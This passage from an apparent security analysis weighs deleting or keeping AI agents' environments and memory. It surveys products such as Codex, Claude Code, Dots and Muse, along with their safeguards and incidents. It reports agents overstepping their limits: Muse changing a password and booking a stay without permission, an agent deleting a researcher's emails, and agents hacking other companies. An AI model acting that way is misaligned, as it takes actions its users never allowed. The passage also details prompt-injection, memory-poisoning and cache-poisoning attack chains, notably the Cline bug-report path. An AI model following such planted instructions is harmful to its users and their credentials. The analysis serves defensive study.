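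Zoning also wouldn't replace teardown. The experiments assume that the attacker can't edit the memory files directly, and the prototype separates its processes mainly through their instructions and tool permissions, not through the operating system. A malicious plug-in with full access to the machine could presumably write to the trusted zone. An operator who keeps memory therefore has reason to use both, because teardown removes the plug-in and zoning limits what hostile notes can do.

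Checking memory for tampering seems to help much less. SeClaw audits its memory and can restore files from an earlier snapshot, but attacks in the 50 memory tasks succeeded only about one percentage point less often on SeClaw than on OpenClaw. One likely reason is that in 40 of those tasks the agent writes the notes itself with its normal tools, so the change doesn't look like tampering.

Dai and colleagues recommend that isolation for sensitive work cover memory and shared files as well as conversations. They add that such defences have yet to be evaluated for effectiveness or for how much useful work they prevent. Ma and colleagues' results provide some of this evidence for zoning. None of these experiments measures how much useful work an agent loses when an operator clears its memory for safety, and the studies of kept notes in the previous section measured the benefits of memory without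 any attacks.

### Using these rates in the simple model

Rates such as 42% or 97 in 120 can't serve as p in the simple model, because every trial contains an attack. The researchers also chose a later task in which the planted text would matter. An instruction to recommend a brand of credit card has no effect on an agent that spends the next month fixing software, even though all of its tasks would count as exposed.

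The rates are more useful for judging c, the average loss from an exposed task. In Xie and colleagues' tests, once the agent had stored the hostile content, the attack succeeded in the later session a little over half the time, so the average loss should be well below the loss from a successful attack. It should be lower still if few later tasks match what the attacker planted.

The experiments can't measure f, the share of compromises that survive deletion, because the researchers chose where to put each attack. They do show that f varies with the kind of attack, from close to 0 for a plug-in that exists only on the deleted machine to close to 1 for hostile notes in memory that the operator keeps.

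The small samples also make these rates uncertain. Under the same conditions, Haiku 4.5 exposed the private key in eight of ten runs in one of Gadgil and colleagues' experiments and in six of ten in another. An attack that fails in all 15 trials could still have a true success rate of up to about 20%.

The models tested are also at least a generation old. None of these studies tested Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in the memory experiments above. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but the results so far don't show steady improvement. Opus 4.7 completely resisted two of Gadgil and colleagues' three attacks but installed the vulnerable package in most runs of the third. GPT-5.5 protected the private key better than GPT-5.2 but did much worse on the other two attacks. An operator who changes models would need to repeat the tests with their own memory files and typical tasks.

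## What current products keep and delete

Whether a hostile note or a malicious plug-in reaches an agent's next task depends on what the product keeps. The table compares the published rules of two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, with those of two always-on personal agents, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. These rules describe how each company intends its product to work and can go out of date within months, so the first column gives their dates.

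| Product and date | What stays after a task | How long | Who can clear it | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud tasks (June 2026) | A container saved after setup | Up to 12 hours | The developer, with effect for everyone who shares the environment | The setup script can read secrets, but the agent can't |
| Claude Code cloud sessions (July and November 2026) | The conversation, and a snapshot saved after setup | The machine goes after a period of inactivity, and the conversation outlasts it | The user, by deleting the session | GitHub credentials and added keys stay outside the machine |
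| Dots (September to December 2026) | Memories and website logins | Logins last until they expire | The user can clear logins or delete the dot, but can't delete a single memory | The model doesn't see saved passwords |
| Muse (September 2026) | Files, memories, credentials and data from connected services | Meta's announcement gives no limit | The user, by disconnecting a service or telling Muse to forget something | The agent uses passwords and cards without seeing them |

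### Coding agents

Codex keeps a prepared container for up to 12 hours, according to OpenAI. It clones the repository, checks out the default branch, runs the setup script and saves the result. When a later task starts from this copy, Codex switches to the branch the task needs and can run a maintenance script to update outdated packages. The copy is a snapshot from before the agent acts, so one task should leave nothing in it for the next. The full setup runs about once a day for a developer who sends tasks all day, but before every task for someone who sends only one each morning.

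Codex discards the cached copy early if anyone changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets. If a change to the repository breaks the cached copy, the developer has to reset the cache by hand. On business and enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. This spares a team repeated setups, but any problem in the setup also affects colleagues' tasks until the cache expires or someone resets it.

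Codex gives secrets only to the setup script, but environment variables (named values that programs on the machine can read) last for the whole task. If a developer misses this difference and stores a database password as an environment variable, the agent can read it, and an attacker could obtain it through a prompt injection that the agent follows.

Claude Code starts each cloud session on a fresh virtual machine. Anthropic caches the result of a setup script only if the script finishes in roughly five minutes, which excludes the projects that would gain most from caching. The 13-minute setup of the Elixir project described earlier would be too slow. Developers of such projects have to shorten the script or wait for it in every session.

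After a period of inactivity, Anthropic takes back the machine. If the user reopens the session, a new machine starts with the conversation history, but any running commands and subagents (helper agents that the main agent started) have stopped, and tasks the user scheduled within the session are gone. Claude Code tells the agent which commands and subagents stopped and which subagents it can resume. Anthropic doesn't list unpushed edits among the things it restores, so it is safest to push work before leaving a session.

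A session counts as inactive even while it waits for the user to approve certain actions or sign in to a connected service. Approvals and short-lived machines are both safety measures, but together they can cause work to be lost. For example, an agent might start a long test run in the evening and then ask permission to use a connected service. If the user doesn't answer until morning, the machine may be gone and the tests will have to start again.

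#### What a fresh machine brings back

Each new Claude Code machine starts clean but then clones a repository that may contain malicious files. According to Anthropic, the clone brings in the instruction file CLAUDE.md and the project's skills, connector settings and *hooks*, which are scripts that run at set points in a session. If a reviewer merges a malicious hook, it can run on every new machine without any action by the model. Such a hook would resemble the plug-in in Niu and colleagues' tests, except that replacing the machine wouldn't remove it. Instruction files and skills that exist only on the developer's own computer don't reach the cloud session, so a compromise of those files doesn't spread to it.

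Some state also outlasts the session through the user's account. If Claude suggests a plug-in and the user adds it, it stays enabled for that account. An attacker who influenced the agent might be able to influence the suggestion, although the user would still have to accept it. Developers can also pull a cloud session into a terminal on their own computer. This transfers the conversation, with the earlier part summarized if the session was long. Any hostile text in it moves from a machine that Anthropic will soon delete to one that the developer will probably keep for years.

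#### Which credentials the agent holds

Anthropic keeps a user's real GitHub credentials outside the session's machine. Git on the machine holds a limited credential, which a proxy (a go-between for network traffic) checks and replaces with the real one. The proxy also lets the agent push only to its current working branch and limits its GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. An attacker who controlled the machine could therefore put malicious code in that branch, but could not push it directly to the main branch.

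The rules for other keys have changed quickly. In July 2026, Claude Code's cloud environments had no store for secrets, and Anthropic warned users not to put keys in environment variables because anyone using the environment could read them. By November, Anthropic had added "network secrets". The platform keeps these outside the machine and attaches them to matching requests after the requests leave the session. Self-hosted environments don't have them.

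Credentials can still enter the machine with the code. When a developer uploads a local repository instead of cloning it from GitHub, Claude Code on macOS and Linux leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain keys or passwords. On Windows, it uploads uncommitted changes to all files the repository tracks, including these.

### Limits on a run and limits on total life

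A published time limit may apply to one session, to a period without activity or to a saved copy. These limits have very different effects on how long a compromise can last, as some products described earlier show:

| What the limit applies to | Example | Longest life it allows |
|---|---|---|
| One session | Mistral's coding agent, 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Time without activity | OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, one hour | No maximum while activity or keep-alive signals continue |
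| Time since the last interaction | Google's agent service, seven days | No maximum if someone returns within each seven days |
| Age of a prepared copy | Codex, 12 hours | 12 hours for the copy, with no effect on how long a task can run |
| Nothing, until someone deletes it | E2B's snapshots | No maximum |

Under Google's rule, a program that an attacker left on the machine could still be there a year later if a scheduled job kept using it.

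In the simple model, suppose an agent does eight tasks a day for 90 days, and each task has the invented 0.1% chance of compromising the environment. If the operator never deletes the environment, about 207 of the 720 tasks are exposed. If the operator deletes it every night, about 2.5 are. Nightly deletion requires 89 extra setups of 201 seconds each, or about five hours in total. If setup time is the only drawback of deletion, keeping the environment is better only if each exposed task does less harm than a delay of about a minute and a half.

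That comparison assumes every compromise stays on the machine. If half of them also survived in the agent's memory, nightly deletion would prevent about 90 exposed tasks instead of 204. An agent that mostly needs its notes and a standard set of tools would still lose little from nightly deletion, but one that depends on a running server or logged-in browser sessions would lose more each night than the model includes.

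Companies that rent sandboxes to developers generally let them keep state as well as delete it. When Modal restores a snapshot, for example, a new machine starts with the old files. A developer who wants teardown by default on such a service has to check both whether the sandbox ends and whether its files are restored in a later one.

Similarly, a customer can't infer from GitHub's word "ephemeral" how long logs, caches or credentials last, so each of those needs its own check.

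### How always-on agents keep state

Claude Code's auto-fix feature roughly follows the cycle described earlier, in which an always-on agent wakes, works, saves its state and sleeps. Based on Anthropic's documentation, the four steps are:

1. **Wake.** A test fails on a pull request, or a reviewer leaves a comment, and GitHub notifies the session.
2. **Run.** The agent investigates. If it is confident of a fix, it makes the change, and if the request is unclear or affects the program's design, it asks the developer first.
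3. **Save.** It pushes the fix to the branch and explains in the session what it did.
4. **Sleep.** It does nothing until GitHub sends another event.

Little of this depends on keeping the machine between events, because the code is on GitHub and the explanation is in the conversation. But the agent can wake only when it receives an event, and GitHub sends none when a change to the main branch creates a merge conflict, so the developer has to open the session and ask. The agent also replies to reviewers through the developer's GitHub account. In some repositories, a comment can start other automatic processes, including some that change a company's servers, and deleting the agent's machine would not reverse those changes.

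#### Dots

OpenAI introduced its always-on personal agents, called dots, on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that its user connects. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* adds that a dot has its own browser, can work with more than 4,000 apps and can control the user's PC if the user connects it. Deleting the dot's cloud computer would not undo changes it had made on that PC.

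A dot's usefulness depends on carrying state between conversations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* gives the example of starting a project in ChatGPT and continuing it in Slack, a workplace chat program. Dots can also take on recurring work and hand parts of it to subagents, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*. The user can therefore give an instruction once and expect the dot to follow it for months. If an attacker gets a hostile instruction into the dot's memory, the dot could keep following that instruction too.

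Memory is also the part that users can control least. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that a dot shares memories with ChatGPT and that users can't view, edit or delete its individual memories. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has. A user who suspected that a dot had saved something harmful could pause or delete the whole dot, but could not find and remove that memory. This is a serious gap in users' control because most of the attacks in the previous section relied on agent memory or instruction files.

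#### Muse

Muse, the personal agent that Meta released on September 8, 2026, keeps even more in one place. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta's AI laboratory, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that each user has a dedicated virtual machine, which holds the main record of everything the user puts into Muse. Sheasha adds that Muse can build its own tools, write connectors to new services, run scheduled jobs and edit itself. These abilities let Muse improve at a user's particular tasks, but they also create places where an attack could persist. For example, a hostile script saved as one of Muse's tools might run again weeks later.

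Meta deals with this mainly by dividing the machine. The harness, the user's workspace and the programs that Muse runs are inside a Linux container, which Meta calls the runtime cell. More sensitive data and the safety services are outside it. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta also blocks some requests from programs in the cell to the operating system. Sheasha compares the result to two separate security domains on one computer.

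This protects what is outside the cell from an attack inside it, but it doesn't remove the attack. An attacker who gained control of the cell could change the user's files and also the harness, which is in the cell too. Anthropic, by contrast, moved the harness out of its hosted agents' containers. Because the cell is separate, a user could in principle replace it and keep what is outside. But the workspace is in the cell, so someone would first have to decide which files were safe to bring back.

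#### Spark and Duet

Google's hosted agent, Gemini Spark, runs on the model Gemini 3.5 Flash and on Antigravity, Google's family of tools for building and running agents, according to an answer from Google's list of common questions quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The answer does not cover where Spark keeps its files or when Google deletes them. Antigravity includes a desktop program, a command-line tool and components for developers, so we can infer little about Spark's machine from the name alone. Anthropic also has a proactive agent, Claude Duet, which thezvi, in *AI #191*, calls the company's answer to Muse and Dots.

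### Safeguards in place of deletion

Companies that keep an agent's state rely on other safeguards to limit harm. Suppose a personal agent reads a hostile email on Monday and saves a note, similar to those in Ma and colleagues' experiments, saying that copies of all invoices must go to a new accounting address. On Friday, the user asks the agent to invoice a customer. Each safeguard would affect this attack differently.

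#### Hiding credentials from the model

Another program can supply an agent's passwords so that the agent never sees them, an arrangement often called credential brokering. In Muse, the agent works with substitute tokens while the real credentials stay in encrypted storage, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. Meta says Muse can also pay with a single-use card number, which is useless to anyone who steals it after the payment.

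A Dots user can choose a saved login in the password manager 1Password, check the website's address there and approve the use of that login. OpenAI says the model doesn't see the password. The user can also type a password into a special form that sends it straight to the browser. As Xcelcor notes, neither method protects a password that the user pastes into the conversation or puts in a document.

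Brokering helps prevent a theft that deletion can't undo, so it is as useful for temporary machines as for persistent ones. But an agent can misuse an account without knowing its password. After a dot signs in to a site, it stays signed in until the login expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, and it doesn't ask for approval at each visit. A prompt injection a week later could therefore use an account that is still signed in. Using a fresh browser for each task would prevent this, but the user would have to approve a new login every time.

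Brokering gives no protection in the invoice example, because the user has already given the agent permission to send email and the attacker doesn't need the password.

#### Checking traffic and actions

Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, which runs on the same virtual machine but outside the cell. According to Meta, nothing Muse does can reach the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel asks the user when necessary. A separate service uses other models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch prompt injection. Sheasha says Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. OpenAI also describes a separate check before a dot acts.

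Such checks are most useful against a malicious program left on the machine. The program may survive for months, but if Sentinel works as intended, the program can't send files to an unknown server or receive new commands from one. The check also treats damage from today's web page and last month's the same way, so it covers persistent attacks without having to identify their source.

An attack that uses a permitted route is harder to stop. The Friday email goes through the user's normal account to an address that looks like an accounting department. To recognise the problem, Sentinel would need to trace the address to a stranger's email on Monday. If it can read only a note in Muse's own memory, the address may look like one of the user's preferences. Xie and colleagues' results with public detectors also suggest caution about classifiers, though Meta's own may do better.

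A simpler check is a list of permitted sites. Claude Code's default setting lets a session reach sites such as package registries and GitHub, and users can choose their own list, allow every site or allow none. The list doesn't cover connector traffic, because that travels through Anthropic's servers. The connection to Anthropic's own service also stays open when users turn off network access, and Anthropic warns that data could leave the machine through it. A list of sites also allows harmful uploads to permitted sites along with useful ones.

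OpenAI lists several such measures that it combines for persistent agents it runs internally: trusted services that manage the agents, sandboxing, automatic review of actions, a separate identity for each agent, and tools for observing what the agents do. A separate identity is especially relevant when an agent keeps state between tasks. If the agent has its own account and permissions, a company can suspend that account without locking out an employee, and can tell the agent's actions apart from the employee's.

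#### Asking the user

Muse asks users before taking sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users can also choose whether it can send messages or only read their mail. Engadget reports that dots come with rules about when to ask, and that users can add their own. According to Mint, in September 2026 a dot needed explicit consent to change a password or permanently delete data. Xcelcor found that by December, OpenAI required users to take over for the most sensitive actions, including password changes and money transfers.

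Requiring the user's approval on Friday might stop the invoice attack, because the request could show the extra address. But the user would have to notice the address in an otherwise correct message, and might assume the agent had a good reason for it. Approval works better when the whole action is suspicious, such as a large transfer that nobody asked for.

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But users will probably scrutinize each request less if an always-on agent sends ten a day than if it sends two a month. Anthropic has responded with a mode that approves safer actions automatically. Dots ask before opening each new website if the user chooses "Always ask", and OpenAI advises against the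 setting that always allows access.

Approvals also tend to come too late to keep an attack from being stored. The companies' examples of actions that need approval are mostly ones that affect something outside the agent or destroy data. Saving a note isn't among them, so the agent could store Monday's instruction without asking anyone. Ma and colleagues' zoned memory adds a check at that earlier point, before a claim from outside becomes something the agent will act on.

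#### Read-only work in the background

Dots look for ways to help when they have no assigned task. During this background research, they can read connected apps but can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control their browser or computer, according to OpenAI's description in Engadget. This is a strong restriction when supervision is weakest. For example, a dot that reads a hostile email overnight can't immediately forward the user's files.

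The restriction ends when the dot starts assigned work, though, and the dot may remember what it read. If it can save the hostile instruction during background research, it may follow the instruction later with its full set of tools, much as Dai and colleagues' agent spread its attack over several sessions. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to stop background research from writing to the dot's memory, or mark what it writes as untrusted. OpenAI's description of the restriction covers apps, the browser and the computer, but not memory.

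In the invoice example, the hostile email could arrive while the dot is doing background research. If the dot saved the note then, Friday's task would be just as exposed as if the user had asked the dot to read the email.

#### Records, forgetting and encryption

Other controls can end a compromise sooner. Muse shows users a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. A dot's Activity page lists its current and past tasks with the steps it took, and users can watch its computer while it works. Someone who reviewed these pages every week might notice invoices going to an unfamiliar address. In the model, this would reduce the number of exposed tasks, though it wouldn't bring back invoices already sent. Users can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things, which is more precise than deleting the whole agent but requires them to know what to name.

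Meta also plans a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so that Meta can't read it. This addresses a different risk of persistence, the growing store of personal data on one company's servers. It would do little against prompt injection, because the agent has to read the data to work and would have the same access when following a hostile instruction.

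There is less evidence about how well any of this works. OpenAI tested whether dots stayed within their permissions as those permissions changed over a series of tasks. It found some moderate violations, but no data theft and no severe breaches, according to Mint. In simulated attacks, OpenAI also found weaknesses in how dots handle sensitive information and ask for confirmation. Meta offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Sheasha says Muse will still make mistakes.

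## Incident reports and the record of disposable build machines

Muse's testers and early users have already run into some of the mistakes that Sheasha expects, and OpenClaw users ran into others earlier in 2026. The table shows our estimate of whether deleting the environment after the task would have prevented the harm in each incident, shortened it or changed nothing. These are inferences from how each incident happened, because nobody has replayed one under a different deletion policy.

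| Incident | Effect of deleting the environment after each task |
|---|---|
| Muse changes a password and books a stay without permission | None |
| An agent deletes a researcher's emails | None |
| Muse sends what look like other people's bank balances | Unclear, because the cause is disputed |
| A flaw lets a Muse user break out of the virtual machine | Doesn't stop the break-out, but leaves less to find on other users' machines |
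| A flaw lets an attacker into a user's Muse machine | Shorter access and less data to take |
| OpenClaw add-ons steal passwords and keys | None for anything already sent |
| OpenClaw add-ons leave a scheduled job or rewrite the agent's files | Ends the attack, if everything they changed is deleted and not reinstalled |

### Actions that take effect outside the machine

In tests before its release, Muse changed a user's password without permission, sometimes disobeyed commands and led people to buy from fraudulent websites, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent*. After the release, it gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace. A Meta employee also reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*,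 which is based on internal posts that Reuters reviewed. Deleting the virtual machine afterwards would not have restored the password or refunded the stay.

In February 2026, an agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She needed a way to interrupt the task, which deleting the environment afterward doesn't provide. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents unexpectedly hacked other companies. Deleting the environment after a task doesn't prevent that kind of harm either, because the harm has already spread outside it.

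Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones, and testers working with Reuters used that permission to get it to read Signal messages. The permission is set on the phone, so a new virtual machine would have had the same access. On Apple laptops, Muse used a different method, which Apple blocked by changing its operating system.

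In one of the most worrying reports, which is also the hardest to classify, Muse gave two bank balances to an employee who had never discussed banking with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether the figures were someone else's or the model had made them up. Meta says that many such messages were inventions and that it has fixed the problem. Deleting environments wouldn't stop the model from inventing balances, and it probably wouldn't help if one of Meta's shared services had mixed up two accounts. It would help only if one person's data had been left on a machine that another person then used, which is unlikely because each user has a separate machine.

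### Flaws in Muse's virtual machines

Muse's machines run on KVM, the part of Linux that lets one computer host many virtual machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws shortly before the launch that could have let someone break out of a machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user read sensitive internal databases, according to a source at Meta and internal documents. It was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Repairs began on August 27, and Muse came out on September 8. One flaw was related to Januscape, a KVM weakness that a researcher discovered in July, according to Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio*.

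Deleting each machine after its task would not have stopped such an attack. A malicious user could have opened an account, broken out during the first task and reached the databases before the task ended. Teardown would also have left the host computer running, with the attacker already on it. Meta's repairs instead limited what the machines could reach, including network addresses and ports. Deletion would have helped other users, though. An attacker on the host might also have reached their virtual machines, which would have contained only the files for a current task, not everything Muse had collected.

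Koebler's source called some of the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers expected a large data breach. Meta says it has improved Muse through internal tests and its bug bounty programme, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws. The programme's top reward is $300,000, for a break-out. The engineers found these flaws before launch, so the episode was a near miss, and the source's prediction of a breach is an opinion.

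Later in September, an outside researcher's report of a different flaw became public. The flaw could have let an attacker into a user's dedicated machine, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). Deletion would have been more useful here, because an intruder would have to get in again for each task. On a persistent machine, an intruder can read what the user added months ago and wait for what the user adds next.

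Persistence could also prolong an intruder's remote access. Blogger Evan Hoffman says Muse offered to set up a remote login to its own machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts*. The article mentions no attack that used this. But if a prompt injection led Muse to set up such a login for a stranger, the login might work for months on a machine that Meta doesn't delete.

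Some attacks on Muse don't involve the cloud machine. On September 21, the security specialist Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software on a Mac could hijack the Muse app and steal the user's login token, according to Clubic's *Meta a-t-elle précipité le lancement de Muse pour devancer un concurrent ?*. Meta fixed the app the next day. Deleting the user's cloud machine would have left the malicious software and the stolen token in place.

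### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw

People extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills, which they mostly download from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to Li, Wu and colleagues' analysis of agent skills, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts by February 5, 2026. One account had published 677 of them. Anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish a skill. The malicious skills installed programs that collected browser passwords, private keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that people use to pay for AI models.

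Deleting a machine can't retrieve anything these programs had already sent, but a disposable machine might have reduced the loss because it starts nearly empty. OpenClaw often runs on a person's own computer, where years of saved passwords may be accessible. A new cloud machine would have exposed only the credentials the user supplied for that task.

Some skills also made changes that remained after the user removed the skills. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that skills posing as automatic updaters registered a scheduled job, which kept the attacker's connection open after the skill was removed. Deleting the machine would have ended the connection. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a study of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes one that persisted through the agent itself by attaching to the start and end of the agent's sessions. Two others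 rewrote the description of the agent's identity and purpose. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 as probably malicious, one of which put the attacker's text into the agent's memory. Replacing the machine would stop these attacks only if the operator didn't copy the altered files to the new one.

An operator can also reinstall the attack by accident if the setup script includes a malicious package or skill. Unit 42 found a skill that claimed to compare banks and brokers but downloaded a list of links from its publisher before every answer. The links earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher can change them at any time. ClawHub has screened skills since February, but Unit 42 found five malicious ones still available between February and May.

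### Missing rates and missing cases

The counts published in these reports can't be turned into a value for p, the chance that a task compromises its environment. *ClawdPwned*'s 49 skills are 1.9% of its sample, while the security company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it examined, according to Unit 42. The two teams took different samples and may have counted different things as malicious. The counts also depend on how active a few attackers are, since *MalSkillBench* notes that most of its 703 skills come from a few large campaigns.

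Even if we knew the share of skills that were malicious, we wouldn't know the share of tasks compromised, which depends on how many people installed each skill. Download counts are a poor guide because the attackers inflated them. We can't calculate a rate from the Muse reports either. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen posts about a product with over 10 million downloads, but most came from Meta employees, who had an easy way to report problems. We don't know how many tasks those employees ran or how many other users noticed a problem and told nobody.

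Published cases may also make deletion look less useful than it is. If an attacker gets into a disposable machine and loses access an hour later when it is deleted, there may be no damage to investigate and no report. Undetected compromises of persistent machines are probably missing from the record too, so the overall bias could be in either direction.

### Why build machines start clean

For years, software companies have deleted machines after each task in *continuous integration*, the automatic building and testing of code whenever someone changes it. In GitHub's version, GitHub Actions, a file in the repository describes each job, and a machine called a *runner* carries it out. GitHub starts most runners itself, uses each one for a single job and then deletes it, according to DevClass, a news site for developers.

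One reason to use a fresh machine for each job is that runners often execute code from strangers. Anyone can open a pull request on a public repository, and the project's tests then run the proposed code. If the next job used the same machine, anything the stranger's code had left there could compromise it. Private DevOps, a consultancy, points out that clean machines also make tests more reliable, since a build may otherwise pass only because an earlier one left something behind.

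Companies can also connect their own computers as *self-hosted* runners, to use hardware they already own or reach an internal network. These don't start clean unless someone sets them up to. *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (2023; not the Khan who timed Docker), explains that with the default installation, a job can start a program that keeps running after the job ends, and changes to files persist. An attacker could replace a common command with a malicious version, and the next job would run it with access to that job's passwords.

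As with agents, using a new machine for each job doesn't protect the job that is attacked. GitHub cancels each job's temporary repository token when the job ends, but an attacker can send the token to another server and use it within a fraction of a second, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*.

### A reused runner at GitHub

In July 2023, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski found that GitHub itself was reusing self-hosted runners in the repository that produced the images for its hosted runners. GitHub required approval to run code from first-time contributors, so the researchers first had to get a harmless change accepted. They created an account on July 17 and submitted a change on July 18, and it was merged on July 20, according to the slides from their talk.

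They scheduled the attack for Friday, July 21. They planned to leave a program on a runner and wait for the nightly build, which used the same machines. That build had a token with full write access to the repository, along with passwords for the systems that made the images. If GitHub had deleted the runner after the first job, the program would have been gone before the nightly build started.

According to Legit Security, an attacker with this access could have put malicious code into the base images of all GitHub's hosted runners. Each customer's job would still have run on a new machine, but that machine would have been compromised from the start. The machines that produce images therefore need at least as much protection as the machines that run tasks.

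Stawinski used the same kind of weakness in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and could have published malicious releases, according to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*. Meta paid a $5,000 bounty, and the recommended fix included disposable self-hosted runners, according to OODA Loop. Researchers carried out both attacks and reported what they found, so the attacks show what was possible but caused no known harm to users.

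### A poisoned cache at Cline

Because each job runs on a new machine, it would normally have to download the same packages again. GitHub avoids this by letting a job save files in a cache under a name, called a key, that later jobs can use to retrieve them. The cache is outside the runner, so it survives the runner's deletion. In *cache poisoning*, an attacker uses one job to save malicious files under a key that a more trusted job will use.

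This became a problem for an AI agent at Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. On December 21, 2025, Cline set up Claude to sort the bug reports that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run shell commands on the runner. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, describes how an attacker could get from there to Cline's publishing passwords:

1. The attacker files a report with a prompt injection in its title, and Claude runs the attacker's program.
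2. The program can't overwrite existing cache entries, so it adds junk until the cache exceeds 10 GB and GitHub removes the legitimate ones.
3. It saves malicious files under the keys that Cline's nightly release job uses.
4. The first runner is deleted. That night, the release job restores the malicious files and runs them with access to the publishing passwords.

The first job had no permission to change Cline's code and ran on a disposable machine. Rizwan credits both precautions with keeping the source code safe. But the two jobs shared a cache, through which a stranger's bug report could affect the company's releases.

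Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline acted only after he published it on February 9, removing the job within 30 minutes. It then tried to replace its passwords but deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. On February 17, someone used the still-active token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. This version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The program was otherwise unchanged, so the damage was small.

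The Hacker News (2026) reports that the thief got the token through the cache, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. Either way, the token remained valid for eight days after the vulnerable job was gone, and deleting machines more often would not have changed that.

Investigators have confirmed cache poisoning elsewhere. In December 2024, an attacker used it to put malicious code into two releases of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for AI, then published two more with an old token that nobody had revoked, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). Socket reports that the first release was available for about 12 hours. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* describes the attack as one of the first publicly known cases in which an outside criminal, not a researcher, altered a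 release this way.

The attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools, was larger. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws. TanStack had adopted temporary publishing credentials, which PyPI recommends because stolen ones soon stop working. The attacker used a poisoned cache to get into the release job and took a still-valid credential from the job's memory.

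### Repairing the cache without giving it up

Adnan Khan had warned of all this in May 2024 in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, which showed that he could poison the cache of Angular, Google's web framework, and reach the keys for its website. The token that let a job write to the cache then kept working for six hours, even after the job had finished. Someone who copied it could go on poisoning the cache after GitHub had deleted the runner. GitHub first called this intentional but changed it around the end of 2024, according to Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular*.

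In June 2026, GitHub closed more of the path by making the main branch's cache read-only for jobs that outsiders can trigger, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). The rule would probably have blocked the path at Cline, where anyone could trigger the job that sorted bug reports. The change slows jobs only slightly. A few projects have to add a separate trusted job to fill the cache, but all other jobs can still restore from it. Cline went further and stopped using caches in any job that handles publishing passwords, which makes those jobs slower but removes the path completely.

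The new rule doesn't protect against a trusted job that installs a malicious package. Adnan Khan pointed out in 2024 that such a package can write to the cache from inside the job and spread to other jobs.

Pre-task snapshots for coding agents, such as Codex's prepared containers, appear to follow the same rule as GitHub's cache, because tasks can start from them but can't write to them.

### Why disposal lasted, and how agents differ

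Deleting build machines didn't drive customers away. GitHub competes with GitLab, Google and others, and any customer who wanted a persistent machine could connect one. Yet most runners are still GitHub's disposable ones, according to DevClass. Some companies also use disposable runners on their own hardware. The energy company Equinor prefers them, according to its *GitHub Actions and Self-Hosted Runners*. The popularity of hosted runners is only weak evidence that customers accept deletion, because customers also choose them to avoid maintaining hardware. But the record shows that a provider can delete machines by default for years and keep its customers, if it also offers a way to recover most of the lost speed.

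Personal agents may not repeat this history, because a build job gains almost nothing from keeping data from earlier runs. Its instructions are in the repository, and it should give the same result every time. In the simple model, r is close to zero for a build, and negative if leftovers change the result. A personal agent that has learned how its user likes to travel becomes less useful when that knowledge is deleted.

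The contents of a build cache are also replaceable. GitHub can discard entries when the cache gets too big because the next job can download the packages again, losing only time. Muse could not download a user's past conversations again from a public source. Cline could give up caching in its release jobs within a day, but removing an assistant's memory would make it a different product.

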